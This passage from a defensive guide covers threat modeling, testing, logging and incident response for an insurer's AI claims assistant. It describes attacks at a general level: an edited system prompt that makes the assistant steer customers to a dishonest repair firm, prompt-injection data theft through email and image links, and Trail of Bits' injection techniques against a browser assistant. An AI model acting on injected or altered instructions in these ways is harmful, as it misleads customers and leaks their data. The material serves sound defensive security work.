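Suppose the person who exploits the flaw runs a dishonest repair firm. Instead of copying claims, they add a sentence to the system prompt. The assistant starts telling customers with burst pipes to hire that firm before the insurer has inspected the damage. Some customers overpay, and some lose part of their claim because the repairs removed the evidence.

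Teams that keep separate risk registers could easily miss this. The infrastructure team lists the database flaw, with stolen records as the consequence. The AI team lists harmful advice, with jailbreaks, planted documents and ordinary mistakes as the causes. Both entries are correct, but neither team has connected them, because the AI team assumes the system prompt is still the text it wrote.

To estimate the risk, the teams need two more invented figures. Say there is a 0.50 chance that the search page's database account can edit the prompt table, and a 0.20 chance that an intruder who can edit it does so:

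0.10 × 0.50 × 0.20 = 0.01

Limiting access to claims doesn't change this figure, because the intruder doesn't need to read any. Training the model to resist planted text doesn't help either, since the model is supposed to follow its system prompt. Either removing the flaw or taking away the account's right to edit prompts reduces the chance to zero. The best repair for the leak therefore doesn't help here, and the teams would not learn this from a threat model that covered only leaks.

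Multiplying likelihood by impact could still put a 1% risk at the bottom of the list. Microsoft objects to ranking risks this way because it makes severe but unlikely failures look acceptable. It would set priority by impact and use likelihood to choose the kind of response. Part of its argument is that behaviour seen once in a million uses may occur thousands of times a day in a global product. This hardly applies to an insurer with 1,000 conversations a day, which would see such behaviour about once in three years. But a single edit to the prompt can affect every customer who asks about a burst pipe, so the insurer has good reason to rank this attack path by its impact.

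### How well have published methods worked?

Researchers have published several threat-modeling methods for AI systems but have tested them much less than their number suggests. Many build on STRIDE, a Microsoft method in which a team checks each part of a system diagram for six kinds of threat, including tampering, information disclosure and false identity. *LLM in the Middle* (2025) applies STRIDE to several ways of deploying a language model. *Securing Agentic AI* (2025) argues that STRIDE can't follow a threat through an agent's memory, planning and tool use, and applies the newer MAESTRO framework to a network-monitoring agent.

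The most useful trial examined a real company's system that resembles the claims assistant. The system reads customers' emails and PDF attachments and writes market reports. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) applied three AI-aware methods to it and compared the results with OWASP's 2025 list of risks for language models. Nine of the ten categories were relevant. ADMIn and ThreatFinderAI each found threats in four of them. The third method found threats in three because it had no entry for prompt injection.

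None of the methods found threats in the other five categories: supply chain, unsafe handling of the model's output, excessive agency, leaks of the system prompt, and misinformation. Some of these gaps are serious for a joint threat model. An attack passes from the model into other software through the model's output, and the claims assistant's leak depends on what the link service does with that output.

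Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues also looked only at the parts of the system that use a language model and the data flowing in and out of them. At the insurer, that scope would have excluded the search page, where the edited-prompt path begins. Seven of the company's developers then read a report of the results. They gave the highest rating to ThreatFinderAI, the only method with its own software tool. One said that, on its own, the team wouldn't have caught the risk of leaks through cloud services. The developers hadn't used the methods, so their ratings are first impressions.

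Van hamme and colleagues tried MATRA on a setup in which an OpenClaw agent answers support emails for a booking website. In the main scenario, a malicious customer sends an email to steal other customers' records.

| Controls | Rated risk of the theft |
|---|---|
| None | Very high |
| A sandbox that blocks the agent's commands from using the network | Very high |
| The sandbox, a list of permitted email recipients, and removal of suspicious links from answers | Moderate |

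The sandbox alone didn't lower the rating, because the agent could still send data by email or in an image address that a chat program loads automatically. The insurer could leave a similar gap by blocking the server's outbound connections but forgetting the link service.

MATRA also covers accidents. In another scenario, a developer makes a routine request and the agent writes a database command without the condition that limits it to one booking, so the command corrupts many records. Read-only database access lowered that risk's rating from high to moderate. All these ratings are expert judgements, and Van hamme and colleagues didn't carry out the attacks to check them.

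*Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) comes closest to a joint model. It puts ordinary break-ins, attacks on the model and prompt injection in the same attack trees for a healthcare assistant, and finds that many paths pass through a few shared points. Nagaraja and Bahsi rated how easy each path is to exploit using part of the CVSS formula and scores for similar known flaws. Prompt injection initially scored 3.89. Strengthening one way in barely helped, because attackers could use another. Strengthening all of them reduced the score to 1.62, while prompt guardrails alone reduced it to 2.22.

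That result favours infrastructure controls, but it may not apply to the insurer. Nagaraja and Bahsi assume that tighter roles make an attack harder for a malicious user with an ordinary account, but an insurer can't take away its customers' right to upload documents.

Both methods also combine steps in a way that can mislead a team working with probabilities. When an attack needs several steps to succeed, the methods use the lowest rating among them, and when the attacker has a choice of steps, they use the highest. The table applies this rule to the insurer's figures.

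| Change | Probability | Lowest-and-highest rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.139 | 0.30 |
| Halve the model's compliance | 0.114 | 0.20 |
| Remove the database flaw | 0.054 | 0.30 |
| Cut broad access to 0.10 | 0.015 | 0.10 |

Under this rule, removing the database flaw appears to achieve nothing. The rule makes sense for a scale of difficulty, because an attacker who can manage the hardest step can manage the rest. Neither paper uses it with yearly probabilities. Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge that the rule may underestimate risk when several moderate paths interact, and they also have teams look at all feasible paths together.

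There is better evidence that a threat model can guide testing. Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes a pre-launch security review of the AI company Perplexity's browser. The testers divided the product into two zones, the user's computer and Perplexity's servers, and traced how the assistant's tools moved data between them. They then found four prompt injection techniques that could extract a user's private email. Perplexity's security lead said the work helped the company close the gaps before launch and that the framework now informs its regular testing. However, testers might have found the same problems without the threat model, and none of these studies compared a joint threat model with two separate ones.

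### Which tests should the teams share?

The insurer's teams should share any test whose result depends on both sides. One is code review, in which an infrastructure engineer and an AI engineer follow a piece of text together from the upload page to the link service. D'Angelo's advice after the Lilli incident gives them a good list of things to look for:

- web addresses that skip the usual login
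- database commands that include field names from a request
- records that the assistant returns without checking who is asking
- prompts, retrieval rules and permission labels stored as ordinary editable rows

An infrastructure engineer could find every item alone, but may need the AI engineer to explain which rows change the assistant's behaviour.

Access tests can also cover both infrastructure and AI security. The testers use each account in turn, including the search page's and the assistant's, and try to read and change every data store. To test the assistant's tools, they can replace the model with a script that executes every instruction. If the script can't open another customer's claim, no planted document can make the real model open it through the same tools. The test gives the same result every time, so the insurer can run it before each release.

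Intrusion tests should follow a whole attack path in a copy of the system with invented customers. To test the edited-prompt attack, the testers start at the search page and try to change what the assistant says about burst pipes. If they fail at the first step, the insurer should give them the search page's database account and let them continue. Otherwise, repairing one flaw could hide that the account can still edit prompts. The test should also record whether anyone noticed and how long staff took to list the customers who had received the altered advice.

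The AI team has to attack the model many times to estimate how often planted text works, because a few failed attempts are weak evidence that the model resists it. Small changes in wording can greatly affect whether an attack works. Trail of Bits found that one of its attacks worked only while the text contained accidental spelling mistakes, and the assistant identified the corrected version as a fraud.

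The AI team should repeat these trials, and check the quality of ordinary advice, whenever the model, the system prompt or the tools change. The results then go back into the joint threat model. Limiting access also reduces the risk added by a change of model. If a new model follows malicious uploads twice as often, the chance of a large leak rises from 0.139 to 0.187 without the limits, but only from 0.015 to 0.021 if the insurer has already limited access.

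### Logs that connect a request to its answer

Suppose an engineer finds that the live prompt differs from the approved copy. The insurer needs to know when the prompt changed, who changed it, and which customers received advice based on the changed version. The web server, the database and the model service may each record part of this information, but nobody can put the parts together unless all three use the same number for each request.

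| What to record for each request | What it tells the investigator |
|---|---|
| Time, user and request number | Who asked, and which other records belong to the request |
| Version and hash of the system prompt | Whether the answer used the altered prompt |
| Model version and settings | Whether a change of model could explain the answer |
| Each retrieved document, with its version | Whether planted text reached the model |
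| Each tool call and its result | Whether data left, and where it went |
| The full answer | What the customer read |

The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) recommends most of these fields. It advises keeping the original answers because a model may respond differently to the same question later. Its list of fields for each request leaves out the prompt version, although elsewhere it recommends keeping a history of prompts. Without that field, the insurer would have to work out from timestamps which prompt each server was using, and the result might be wrong if a server had kept an old copy in memory.

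The team also needs a record of what each identifier in the logs refers to. *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (Yun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could work out which records an agent at a simulated bank had cited, using logs in which the agent cited its sources by short labels. In 28 cases, the question couldn't be answered reliably without a table linking the labels to the records. One model gave an unsupported answer in 26 of them. It happened to be right in 22 of those 26, but an investigator couldn't have told the right answers from the wrong ones. Answers were better supported when the models had the table. At the insurer, the label "document 3" in a log is of little use unless another record shows which file it refers to.

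Intruders may also alter the logs. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a study of OpenClaw's records, suggests comparing the program's logs with the saved conversation. If a tool call appears only in the logs, someone may have tampered with the conversation. This works only if an intruder can't change both, so the claims assistant's database account should have no access to the logs.

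Detailed logs create a privacy problem because uploaded documents include medical letters. But according to Microsoft's advice on incident response, minimal logging and short retention limit what investigators can learn, and companies should settle this conflict before an incident. TechInformed reports that the audit logs for Microsoft 365 Copilot show who used the assistant, when, and which files it referred to, but investigators have to get the full prompts and answers from a separate tool. The insurer could similarly keep the request numbers, versions and file references in a log that many analysts can search, and the text in a store that few people can open.

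Connected logs can also reveal an attack sooner. After investigating the break-ins to systems running LiteLLM, RAGFlow and Kestra, Microsoft advised defenders to treat separate warning signs as parts of one attack. At the insurer, a burst of database errors from the search page might look like a software bug, a changed prompt like routine editing, and a rise in answers that name one repair firm like a quirk of the model. If all three happen within an hour, someone should investigate immediately. Alerts still need checking. TechInformed notes that in Microsoft's playbook, a jailbreak flag is a sign of a possible attack, not proof of one.

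### Restoring the prompt and the index

Microsoft recommends stopping the harm first and investigating in parallel, while the Coalition for Secure AI recommends copying the evidence before containing the incident. The insurer can do both. It can turn off the assistant and the link service immediately and send customers to an ordinary form, since this destroys very little evidence. Restoring the prompt would overwrite evidence, so an engineer should first copy the altered row, the database logs and the current index.

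The insurer then has to close the database flaw, or the intruder can edit the prompt again. After that, an engineer restores the approved prompt from a copy outside the database, restarts the servers to clear the altered version from memory, and checks the hash of the prompt the model receives.

Restoring the index is harder. A backup from before the attack lacks every document customers have uploaded since, so the insurer has to add those again. Doing this automatically would also bring back any planted documents, so engineers have to find and remove them from the original files as well as the index. An old backup may also restore old permissions, or claims the insurer has since deleted at a customer's request.

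Because a model's answers vary, one good answer doesn't show that the repair worked. Microsoft recommends testing and monitoring for a period after each repair. The insurer could ask the restored assistant the same questions about burst pipes many times, in different words, before reopening it to customers. The Coalition for Secure AI also recommends practising regularly how to restore a system. An insurer that has never practised may discover during an attack that its only copy of the approved prompt was in the database.

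### Who takes charge?

Published advice differs on who should lead the response to an AI incident. The Coalition for Secure AI's example makes an incident commander accountable for declaring an incident and taking the model offline, an AI engineer for the technical investigation, and the legal team for what the company tells outsiders. Virginia ODGA's *AI Incident Response Playbook Template*, written for state agencies, makes the AI system's owner accountable for leading the investigation.

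Neither arrangement quite suits the edited prompt. An AI engineer may know little about database logs, and the owner of the claims assistant may be reluctant to shut down a service they are responsible for keeping available. Microsoft's advice is more useful here because it puts one person clearly in command, and that person doesn't have to be the leading technical expert. The insurer could divide the work as follows.

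| Task | Who decides | Who does the work |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the diagram and list of paths up to date | Owner of the claims assistant | Both teams |
| Set access rights and repair the database flaw | Head of infrastructure security | Infrastructure team |
| Test the model and approve a new version | Head of the AI team | AI team |
| Declare an incident and switch off the assistant | Incident commander | Whoever is on duty |
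| Investigate | Incident commander | One person from each team, working from the same timeline |
| Decide which customers to warn | Head of claims, with legal advice | Claims staff |

The person on duty at night needs permission to switch the assistant off without waiting for the commander. An unnecessary shutdown slows the insurer's service for a few hours, while a delay lets the assistant send more customers to the dishonest firm.

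The Coalition for Secure AI proposes that model providers secure the servers that run the model, and that customers handle prompts, application filters and incident detection. The contract should specify how quickly the provider must report a break-in and whether it will tell the insurer before changing the model. Without notice of model changes, the AI team won't know when to repeat its trials.
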